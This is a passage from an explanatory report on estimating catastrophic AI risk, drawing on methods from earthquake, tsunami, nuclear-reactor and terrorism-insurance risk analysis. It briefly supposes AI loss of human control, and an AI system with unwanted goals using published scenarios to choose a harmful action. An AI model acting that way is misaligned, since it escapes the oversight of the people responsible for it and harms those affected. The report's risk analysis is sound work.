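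*Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) examined 30 assessments, nearly all for nuclear sites, and found that the level of procedure had little effect on the width of the uncertainty ranges. Assessments outside the guidelines did vary more from one to another. The two researchers were surprised that the ranges were about as wide for shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 475 as for shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. One would expect more uncertainty about the rarer shaking, so some logic trees may omit uncertainties that matter only in the tail.

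### The mean or a percentile

Designers of critical facilities often use either the mean curve or the 84th percentile curve. The mean is very sensitive to how unsure the experts are. Around 1990, the US power industry's research institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each carried out a large study of the same nuclear sites. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recount that the median curves were broadly similar, but Livermore's mean curves were significantly higher because its experts gave wider ranges.

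A log-normal curve shows why. If the logarithm of the yearly probability has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the paths, then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The mean is 1.6 times the median when $\sigma$ is 1 and 7.4 times the median when $\sigma$ is 2. The mean equals the 84th percentile when $\sigma$ is 2 and exceeds it when $\sigma$ is larger, which makes the mean the more cautious estimate.

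A single expert can cause much of the spread. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, one expert's model of how shaking weakens with distance dominated Livermore's percentile curves. The working group concluded that those curves should not be used to set the design level and that Livermore's mean might not be realistic. The developer's average has the same weakness, since one model supplies 99% of it.

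Seismologists also disagree about what the weights mean. Some treat them as probabilities, take the mean curve as the hazard, and see no meaning in percentiles of a probability. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defends treating the weights as probabilities as long as nobody takes a branch to be literally "true". Others report percentiles. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), doubt that real branches can both avoid overlapping and together cover every possibility, as they must for the weights to be probabilities.

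Marzocchi and colleagues agree with the second camp and use coins to explain why. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%. If they pick again before every toss, 54% of tosses will land heads in the long run. But a logic tree describes a case where the same unknown coin is tossed every time, so the long-run share is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%.

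They are right about the long run, but 54% is still the correct chance for the next toss for someone who doesn't know which coin is in use. The mean is therefore enough for a decision about one year if the weights are reasonable, but a decision about many years also requires the separate branches.

When there are only a few model families, a small change in their weights can shift a percentile sharply. The developer's mean is 3.4%, its median is 0.1% and its 84th percentile is 10%. If the weight on the loss-of-control model fell from 17% to 15%, the mean would move only from 1.7% to 1.5%, but the 84th percentile would drop from 10% to 0.1%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk limit may call for upper-bound estimates, while choosing between safeguards may not. An 84th percentile used as the upper bound here would be highly sensitive to the weights.

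Marzocchi and colleagues propose treating the branches as a sample from a wider range of possible models. Even if 15 branches are a fair sample, the true value has a 13% chance of lying outside their range. With three branches, the chance is 50%. The analyst can fit a smooth curve to the branches, but must then decide how to treat gaps. For Redding in California, the 7,200 branches of a state-wide model fall into two clusters. If both clusters represent real possibilities, the curve should have two peaks. If they are only the two extremes that modellers happened to explore, the analyst should fill the gap. The developer has to make the same decision about the gap between 0.1% and 10%.

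### The branch missing before the Tohoku earthquake

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku region of Japan caused a tsunami that led to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. The official hazard assessment had put the largest likely earthquake in the area at about magnitude 7.7, according to *Tohoku earthquake* (2011), by the seismologists Kagan and Jackson. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 90 times as much energy.

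Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017) later calculated how much this one assumption mattered. In *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, they estimated the tsunami hazard at a point off Fukushima as of March 10, 2011, the day before the earthquake. Their old model limited earthquakes to roughly the largest sizes on record. Their new model let neighbouring segments of the fault break together, with magnitudes of up to 9.6.

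| Yearly probability of a higher tsunami | Height, old model | Height, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 m | 25 m |

In a reconstruction of the 2011 tsunami, the water rose 6.9 m at that point. The old model gave a yearly probability of less than 1 in a million for a tsunami that high, and the new one gave about 1 in 1,000. The old calculation included a logic tree, but its four branches covered only how far real tsunami heights scatter around calculated ones. All four had the same limit on earthquake size, so nobody could have seen the danger from the spread between them.

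Some of this is hindsight, because the new model uses patterns of fault movement that researchers learned from the 2011 earthquake. But researchers had already written about the possibility of a much larger earthquake. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012) lists earlier estimates of magnitude 8.5 to 9.6 for the largest earthquakes on faults of this type, although one statistical method had given only about 8.3 for the whole world. The higher figures come partly from comparing the movement of the Earth's plates with the movement that known earthquakes account for. In the journal version of their paper, Kagan and Jackson (2013) report that this kind of reasoning predicts about five magnitude 9 earthquakes a century worldwide, which is how many happened.

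The plant's owner, TEPCO, lacked a different branch, one for tsunami-causing earthquakes off Fukushima. In July 2002, a government research body warned that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, including there. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, there was no source model for that stretch because no tsunami was on record there, and the company left the warning to a study of probabilistic methods by Japan's civil engineering society. In *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, a 2006 conference paper, TEPCO staff accepted that a tsunami might exceed the design height. The company made trial calculations in 2008 and then searched for deposits from an ancient tsunami, but the question was still under consideration when the earthquake struck. In Sugino and colleagues' calculation, adding the location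 would not have been enough without also raising the maximum earthquake size, because their old model already allowed such earthquakes off Fukushima.

Even a 1% weight on the new model would have raised the mean yearly probability of a tsunami above 6.9 m to about 1 in 100,000, at least ten times the old figure. A 10% weight would have raised it to about 1 in 10,000. The median would have stayed below 1 in a million in both cases.

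An assessment can include many branches and still omit the worst one. In a 2020 tsunami assessment for the Nankai Trough, another Japanese fault, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion combined 348,345 weighted calculations but left out the largest possible earthquake. A developer could likewise run thousands of attack-chain simulations without giving any weight to loss of control.

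Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) reject the whole method in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, arguing that it conflicts with earthquake physics and that nobody has validated it by objective testing. The second objection applies even more strongly to AI risk models. A logic tree is still useful for showing which possibilities analysts considered and how much weight they gave each, but its long use in engineering is not evidence that expert weights are accurate.

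*Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) proposes making model weights depend on the size of the event. It measures how far each model departs from the record at increasing magnitudes and treats the pattern as a sign of structural bias. An analyst of AI risk could compare an attack-chain model with recorded losses of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. If the model fell further short at each step, its figures for trillion-dollar losses would deserve less trust. The analyst would still be extrapolating, and the test would provide little evidence about loss of control.

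### Models with shared ancestry

Climate scientists have a different problem with weights because their models share code. Norwegian, Italian and Taiwanese groups, for example, have all built climate models on parts of an American one. If every model gets equal weight, code used in several models counts several times, and so does any mistake in it.

One scheme that climate scientists use gives model $i$ a weight proportional to

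$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

$D_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s output and observations, so the numerator is larger for models that match observations better. $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$, so the denominator grows with each model similar to $i$. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ determine how quickly these contributions shrink as distance increases. Two identical models each get half the weight that one would get alone, and a model with no similar models keeps its full weight.

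Suppose the developer has five versions of its attack-chain model, each giving 0.01%, along with the incident model and the loss-of-control model. With equal weights, the seven models average 1.45%. With nine versions of the attack-chain model, the average would fall to 0.93%, and the developer would meet its 1% limit without learning anything new. If the formula treats the five versions as identical, they share the weight of one model and the average returns to 3.4%. If each pair of versions has a similarity term of 0.8 instead of 1, the average is 3.2%. A logic tree can also make the versions share one model's weight, by putting the families at the first fork and the versions at the second.

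The analyst should judge similarity by how people built the models, as well as by their results. Two unrelated models may agree because both are right, and a formula based only on output would penalise that agreement. Models can also share errors without looking alike. Jackson and colleagues say that standard components, such as a common list of attack steps, would make risk models easier to compare and save teams from duplicating work. But any mistake in a component would spread to every model that used it. Teams could also share errors if they used the same language model to play invented experts and give estimates.

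The larger difficulty is that AI risk models have no good equivalent of $D_i$. Jackson and colleagues propose partial checks, such as testing how much the answer depends on each input, or whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a stable model with the wrong structure can still pass them, as the old tsunami model might well have done.

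Equal weights for families are also easy to manipulate when there is no score for performance. Anyone who adds a fourth family gives it a quarter of the weight, however weak the argument for it. Counting sudden and gradual loss of control as separate families, each at 10%, would raise the average from 3.4% to 5%. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, but the developer should have people outside the modelling teams decide what counts as a family and publish their reasons.

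### Risk over ten years

In the coin example, every toss uses the same unknown coin. Structural error in a risk model likewise persists from year to year. If the loss-of-control model is right this year, it is probably right next year too, so the developer can't treat the years as independent.

Suppose that the three yearly figures stay the same for ten years and that one family is right throughout. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

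$$P_{10} = 1 - \sum_i w_i (1-p_i)^{10}$$

The ten-year risk is 0.1% in the attack-chain model, 1% in the incident model and 65% in the loss-of-control model. With equal weights, the average is 22%. An analyst who first averages the yearly risks, which gives 3.4%, and then compounds that average over ten years gets 29%. This is wrong because it treats the risk as if a new model family were picked at random every year. The error is larger over 50 years, where the correct figure is 35% and compounding the average gives 82%.

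The correct figure is lower because, if the loss-of-control model is right, several catastrophes are likely in the period, and they count only once toward the chance of "at least one". The 22% also combines a two-thirds chance that the ten-year risk is 1% or less with a one-third chance that it is 65%.

Structural error need not be permanent. If developers switched to a fundamentally different kind of AI after five years, and that made all three families equally likely again, the ten-year figure would be 26%. To use that figure, an analyst would need a reason to think the old error had gone.

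### Several developers in the same year

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose five developers release similar systems, and each system has the same three estimates. Multiplying the risk as if the five were unrelated assumes that a different family could be right for each one. If a single family is right for all five, whatever makes one system hard to control also makes the others hard to control.

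| Assumption about the five developers | At least one catastrophe in a year | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 3.4% risk | 15.8% | 0.04% |
| One family is right for all five | 13.8% | 0.29% |
| All five systems fail together or not at all | 3.4% | 3.4% |

With a shared structure, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls slightly, but the chance of three or more rises about eightfold. The expected number of catastrophes is the same in every row. The last row is an extreme case in which all five systems contain the same flaw and the same event triggers it in all of them.

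A regulator who reviewed each developer separately would see a 3.4% risk five times and could not tell these cases apart. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem because they often assessed one reactor at a time. In a safety report, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded from Fukushima that sites with several reactors need to be assessed against hazards that can strike all of them (IAEA, 2018).

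Because the developers' estimates share the same model weights, a first catastrophe caused by one developer's system should also raise regulators' estimates for the others. The weight on the loss-of-control model would rise from 33% to 99%, and the yearly estimate for each other developer from 3.4% to 9.9%. If the developers' risks were treated as independent, that estimate would stay at 3.4%.

### What quiet years show

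A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against the loss-of-control model, because all three model families gave such a year a high probability. Updating by Bayes' theorem therefore lowers that model's weight slowly.

| Quiet years | Weight on the loss-of-control model | Mean yearly estimate | 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 3.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 10% |
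| 10 | 15% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The weight would fall below 1% only after 38 quiet years. The 84th percentile falls a hundredfold in the tenth year, though nothing special happens in that year. The data barely distinguish between the other two families, which each still have a weight of about 42% or 43% after ten quiet years.

Evidence from several developers could accumulate faster, but only if their systems are similar. One quiet year for five such developers would count as much as five quiet years for one and would lower the weight to 23%. However, developers with similar systems would also share the risk.

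The table assumes that each year tests the same kind of system, but AI systems change quickly. The weights should depend on the probability that each family gave to a catastrophe from the systems in use at the time. Suppose the loss-of-control model gives 10% for next year's systems but would have given only 0.1% a year for the weaker ones of the past decade. Ten quiet years would then leave its weight at 33% and the estimate for next year at 3.4%. A developer's quiet decade would be weak evidence that next year's systems are safe, because the loss-of-control model also gave such a decade a probability of about 99%.

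This reasoning can keep a pessimistic model from ever losing weight, because its supporters can always say the danger starts with the next system. To prevent that, the developer should have each team write down its yearly probabilities before each release. A team that had given 10% for last year's systems would then have to accept that its model loses weight.

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. If every catastrophe did, anyone looking back would see only quiet years, whichever model family was right. On one view, survivors should therefore learn nothing from their quiet past, and the loss-of-control model should keep its 33%. Others reply that survival is itself evidence, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the shooters meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

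The dispute matters much less for the developer's estimate than for an estimate of human extinction, because most catastrophes above a threshold of several million deaths would leave billions of people alive to observe them. If 1 catastrophe in 10 left no observers, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the weight to 16% on the first view and 15% on the second.

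## Outcomes that none of the models contains

The weights on the developer's three model families add up to 100%, so its average gives no probability to all three being wrong. Even if the three agreed, they could all omit the same route to catastrophe. For instance, every branch of the old tsunami model for Fukushima had the same limit on earthquake size.

The value of agreement among models depends on whether they could fail separately. Suppose each of three risk models has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1%. But if half of each model's 10% comes from a source that all three share, such as a list of scenarios that every team copied, the chance is about 5%. A fourth model based on the same list would hardly lower that chance.

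### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. They argue that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If $m$ is the report's figure, $q$ is the chance that its argument is flawed, and $r$ is the risk of catastrophe in that case, the total probability is

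$$P = (1-q)\,m + q\,r$$

The report supplies only $m$, so the reader has to estimate $q$ and $r$. Suppose the report's answer is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the risk given a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

$$P = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Even if a report calls a catastrophe impossible, only the first term becomes zero, and the possibility of error still adds to the total.

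An error rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Models of fast-changing systems can fail far more often. In the COVID-19 scenario hub, variants that the scenarios hadn't allowed for disrupted half of the published rounds.

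Errors can enter an estimate through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Changing a risk model's structural assumptions one at a time might catch an error like the one at Castle Bravo, but it would probably miss the other two.

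The main test case came from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists argued that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival so far was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

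The correction matters mainly when the models' estimates are very low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the developer's models are wrong, and that the yearly risk is 5% if they are. The developer's average of 3.4% would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. If all three estimates had been 0.01%, the corrected figure would be 0.51%, about 50 times as high.

Errors can also make an estimate too high. If the loss-of-control model had a 50% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were only 0.1%, its 10% estimate would fall to about 5%. Ord and colleagues accept that correcting for possible errors can lower an estimate. Their correction usually raises estimates because they apply it to very low ones, which have little room to fall.

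### Is the last number invented?

A critic can reasonably say that the one in a million above is made up, because nobody can measure the risk that remains if an argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that for the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine near Geneva, people have very little idea what this number should be. But leaving it out and accepting a report's figure as the total amounts to setting the whole error term to zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, adds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert probabilities. They can't wait for better ones, because doing nothing is also a choice.

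A decision may not require an exact probability. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the assumption that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the error term would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a separate argument for it.

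The developer can do the same with its limit of 1% a year. If all its models agreed on 0.01%, and there was a 10% chance that they were all wrong, it would stay within the limit as long as the risk if they were wrong was below about 10%. Its experts would only have to judge whether that risk was above or below 10%.

Ord and colleagues also respond to doubts about their method. Even if there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example would still be about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

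Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid an action just because someone can imagine it causing a disaster. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

These replies justify including the error term, but they don't show that it is large. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the earlier collider argument, their new upper bound was less than 1 in a trillion a year, far lower than the old one. If an argument fails, it is sensible to fall back on what one would have believed without it. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists had several layers of argument, and a flaw in one would not invalidate the others. Any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep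 their electric charge, and the Earth's survival of similar black holes made by cosmic rays would then be evidence of safety. Even if they could lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars.

Layers of argument can't justify unlimited confidence, though. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on that safety analysis spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. The chance that all the layers share a mistake must be vastly greater than that.

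For AI, the other model families provide part of the fallback. If the attack-chain model is wrong because it omits loss of control, the loss-of-control model provides an estimate of that missing risk. The developer's weighted average therefore already covers some of the error term, leaving only the outcomes outside all three families.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In nuclear power, people can compare a calculated risk with later events. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 government study found that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the probability at about 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

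The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with a calculation. According to the American Nuclear Society, one official wondered before the work began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who led the study, used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. His team estimated the probability of each chain of failures and added them up, which gave a core melt a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

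Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), challenged the study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group to review it. The group reported in 1978 (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the commission's summary, the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that the study had greatly understated their error bounds. Lewis, who chaired the group, also praised the method on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. In January 1979, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate.

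Some analysts thought the study was too pessimistic. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc. judged that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compares the study's predictions with reactor experience. It cites an industry report that accepted that the bounds might be too narrow but disputed that they were "greatly" so.

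In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The table compares this record with the rate of 1 in 20,000, using rounded totals for reactor operation. The world count excludes smaller cases of melted fuel.

| What to count | Reactor-years | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
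|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts in the United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Major accidents worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Reactors destroyed in those accidents | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The American record is compatible with the study's central figure. If the true rate had been one-twelfth of that figure, the chance of at least one American core melt would have been only about 2%. The worldwide record suggests a somewhat higher rate than the study's, but it is a less fair test because the study examined American designs, and Chernobyl's design was very different.

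The 0.4% is based on the assumption that reactors fail independently, which was false at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled three of them. Rasmussen's team calculated the risk of one reactor at a time, so their model did not include several reactors melting down together. Their estimate of the overall frequency of accidents was roughly right, or at least not wildly wrong, so checking it would have given little warning of that omission.

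This comparison also needed thousands of reactor-years of operation from a technology that changed slowly. AI developers replace their systems far too quickly to build up a similar record for any one of them.

### Leak terms

Risk analysts can reserve some probability for missing causes inside the model. This reserve is a leak term. In a network where any one of several causes is enough to produce an event, the probability of the event is

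$$P(Y=1) = 1 - (1-p_0)\prod_{j}(1-p_j)^{x_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if listed cause $j$ is present and 0 if not, $p_j$ is the chance that this cause alone produces the event, and $p_0$ is the leak. Suppose an attacker can enter a network through phishing or through unpatched software, and each works 10% of the time. A leak of 5% raises the chance of entry from 19% to 23%.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model would normally have leak terms and that theirs omits some paths to success, but they set the terms to zero to keep the first version simple. That is understandable for comparing AI systems within known scenarios, but it makes the total hard to use as an estimate of all cyber risk.

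A leak's position in the model matters as much as its size. If the developer's attack-chain model included the 5% leak at the entry step, its estimate would rise only from 0.01% to about 0.012%, because the attacker would still have to complete every later step. A leak at the final event covers catastrophe by any unlisted route, and only a leak there can represent a danger that doesn't follow the chain. Adding a 0.1% leak at that point would raise the estimate to 0.11%.

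The analyst also has to assign a range of possible losses to the leak. If the analyst assumes that unlisted events are no worse than listed ones, the leak raises the exceedance curve but doesn't extend it to larger losses. If 1 in 10 of the events in the 0.1% leak would cost more than $1 trillion, the leak adds 0.01% to the yearly probability of a loss that large, even if no listed scenario would cost that much.

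A developer could estimate the size of the leak by counting how many later incidents were missing from past years' scenario lists. If 5 of 50 incidents were missing, the leak would be about one-ninth of the total frequency of the listed scenarios. That is probably too low for catastrophes, because analysts find it easier to list the kinds of incident that happen often.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want to reduce the number of missing events by writing scenarios and asking insurance specialists to estimate their risk, a process that they call dark speculation. In their framework, an event starts out unimagined, becomes imagined when somebody writes it down, and becomes observed if it happens. Each round has six steps:

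1. An agency writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates its yearly probability and the loss it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed events into a new overall estimate.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new figures.
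6. It writes another scenario, and the process repeats.

A scenario sets out the people and AI systems involved, what each does, and how one event leads to the next. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The most useful scenarios contain a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, an AI company could have noticed the terrorist's questions and alerted the security services, which could then have checked laboratories.

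The updated estimate multiplies frequency by average loss for each group of events and adds the results:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \lambda_O\,\xi_O + \lambda_I\,\xi_I$$

$\lambda$ is the number of events per year, $\xi$ is the average loss per event, and the subscripts distinguish observed events from imagined ones. Suppose observed events happen once every two years and cost $200 million each, which comes to $100 million a year. The underwriters judge that an imagined event would happen once a century and cost $50 billion, which adds $500 million a year. The updated estimate is $600 million a year.

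An analyst outside the process might think of the imagined event and include it. If the probability of that is $\pi$, the analyst's estimate is too low by $(1-\pi)\lambda_I\xi_I$ on average. With $\pi$ at 20%, the average shortfall is $400 million and the average estimate is $200 million. Carpenter and colleagues show that such an analyst also underestimates how much losses vary.

One paper finds that the exercise helps most in its early rounds if outside analysts gradually notice the same dangers anyway. For each category of risk, the agency should stop when another round would cost more than it is likely to add. That point may never arrive if new dangers keep appearing. In the paper's model, more detailed scenarios reduce the error in the underwriters' loss estimates but don't change the expected loss.

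The main result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues treat the underwriters' figures as correct on average, so leaving out an imagined event always makes the estimate worse. If underwriters consistently overestimated such events, each new scenario would add to the error. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that catastrophes arrive independently at a steady rate, although they acknowledge that one attack can encourage others and that failures can spread between sectors.

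Expected losses must be finite as well. The power law that Henderson and colleagues fitted to victim counts has an infinite mean, so it falls outside the framework. The results about variation also require a finite variance, which excludes even the thinner-tailed Pareto curve used earlier to illustrate damage per attack. Capping losses would make the mean and variance finite, but the answer would then depend heavily on the cap the analyst chose.

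The updated estimate still includes no probability for unimagined events. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains. A developer that used dark speculation would therefore still need a leak term. The developer could lower that term when a new scenario covered part of it, but should not set it to zero.

Publishing scenarios could also help attackers, or lead an AI system with unwanted goals to choose a harmful action that nobody had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, but fewer people could then check or improve them.

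### The terrorism-insurance data call

The US government already runs part of this process for terrorism. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress created a programme that pays most of the insured losses above a certain level. Every year, the Treasury Department publishes a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta.

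*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how this "data call" works. The call began in 2016 and has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, with a response rate of at least 90%. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. It specifies the exact crash site and assumes cloud service returns within a week. Insurers estimate their total losses and how much they, other insurers and the government would pay. A contractor combines the answers so the Treasury does not see individual companies' figures.

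In August 2026, Carpenter and his two co-authors proposed a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. They argue that insurers have the staff, computing power and daily practice in estimating losses that most war games lack. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. The results could also help private insurers that want to cover AI, but the proposal doesn't depend on insurers offering that cover.

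The difficulty is that a car bomb damages one part of one city, whereas an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues reply that a cyberattack or an epidemic would cause many of the same kinds of loss whether or not AI was involved, and that in 2001 many people also thought terrorism was uninsurable. Their reply is persuasive for misuse of AI, because insurers have experience of similar damage. It is less persuasive for a permanent loss of human control, because there are no comparable past claims and there might be no working insurance market afterward.

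Another limitation of the data call is that it mainly collects estimates of losses, while dark speculation also needs the probability of the attack. Ten years of data calls are good evidence that a government can get insurers to estimate the cost of events they have never seen, but almost no evidence that underwriters can estimate how likely such events are. This matters because most of the disagreement between the developer's three models is about probability.

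### When scenarios inflate the estimate

Writing scenarios can also push estimates too high. Adding a detail can't make a story more probable, but it often makes it more believable. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group about the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave a higher probability, although the first group's question also covered such floods.

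Separating the people who write a scenario from those who estimate its probability is meant to limit this effect, because writers have to make the story convincing, while underwriters can be sceptical. Suppose a scenario would cost $1 trillion. If its writers, after weeks of working on it, gave it a 1% chance each year, it would add $10 billion to the expected yearly loss. If independent underwriters put the chance at 0.01%, it would add $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this practice would calm exaggerated fears about AI.

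Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that separation improves the estimate, but only if underwriters cut the probability of an exaggerated scenario enough to offset its enormous losses. They assume that underwriters correct more strongly as the exaggeration grows, but they have no data on whether real ones do. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the process can wrongly push the estimate over a regulator's limit, an error that an analyst who ignored the scenario would have avoided. Such false alarms are more likely in early rounds, when a single scenario has more influence on the average.

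Underwriters can also be too sceptical. In 2010, an underwriter who relied on the local earthquake record might have given almost no chance to the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck off Tohoku the next year. Separating the two groups protects underwriters from the writers' enthusiasm, but the underwriters still rely on past claims. The agency could ask them to explain any very low probability and to say whether it rests on evidence against the scenario or only on the lack of a precedent.

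The number of scenarios can distort the total as well. If the agency sends the underwriters descriptions of ten versions of a cyberattack and they give each a 0.2% chance, the total is about 2%. The same underwriters might have said 0.5% if asked about that kind of attack in general. The agency could ask for the general probability first and then have the underwriters divide it among the versions, with a share for versions that nobody has written. But a general question can also make people forget some of the ways an attack could happen, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. The agency could at least measure how much the wording changes the answer by putting each question to a different group of underwriters.

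## Disagreement among experts and ranges instead of single probabilities

An AI expert's answer can depend on how a question is worded, just as an underwriter's can depend on the agency's wording. This matters to the developer because its loss-of-control estimate depends largely on expert judgement, and many public estimates of catastrophic AI risk come from surveys of experts. Each respondent in such a survey acts as one model in an ensemble, so the mean of the answers is an equal-weight linear pool.

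Many people in the field quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal human extinction, while others include lesser disasters. Comparing two people's figures therefore doesn't reliably show whether they agree about the risk.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The team divided AI risk into 24 kinds. Experts rated only the kinds they said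 they knew about, so the number of raters per kind varied, from 34 to 163.

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk could cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm like the worldwide collapse of democracy. In a scenario where governments and companies added no new AI safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts also considered a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards.

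| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% interval for the mean | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

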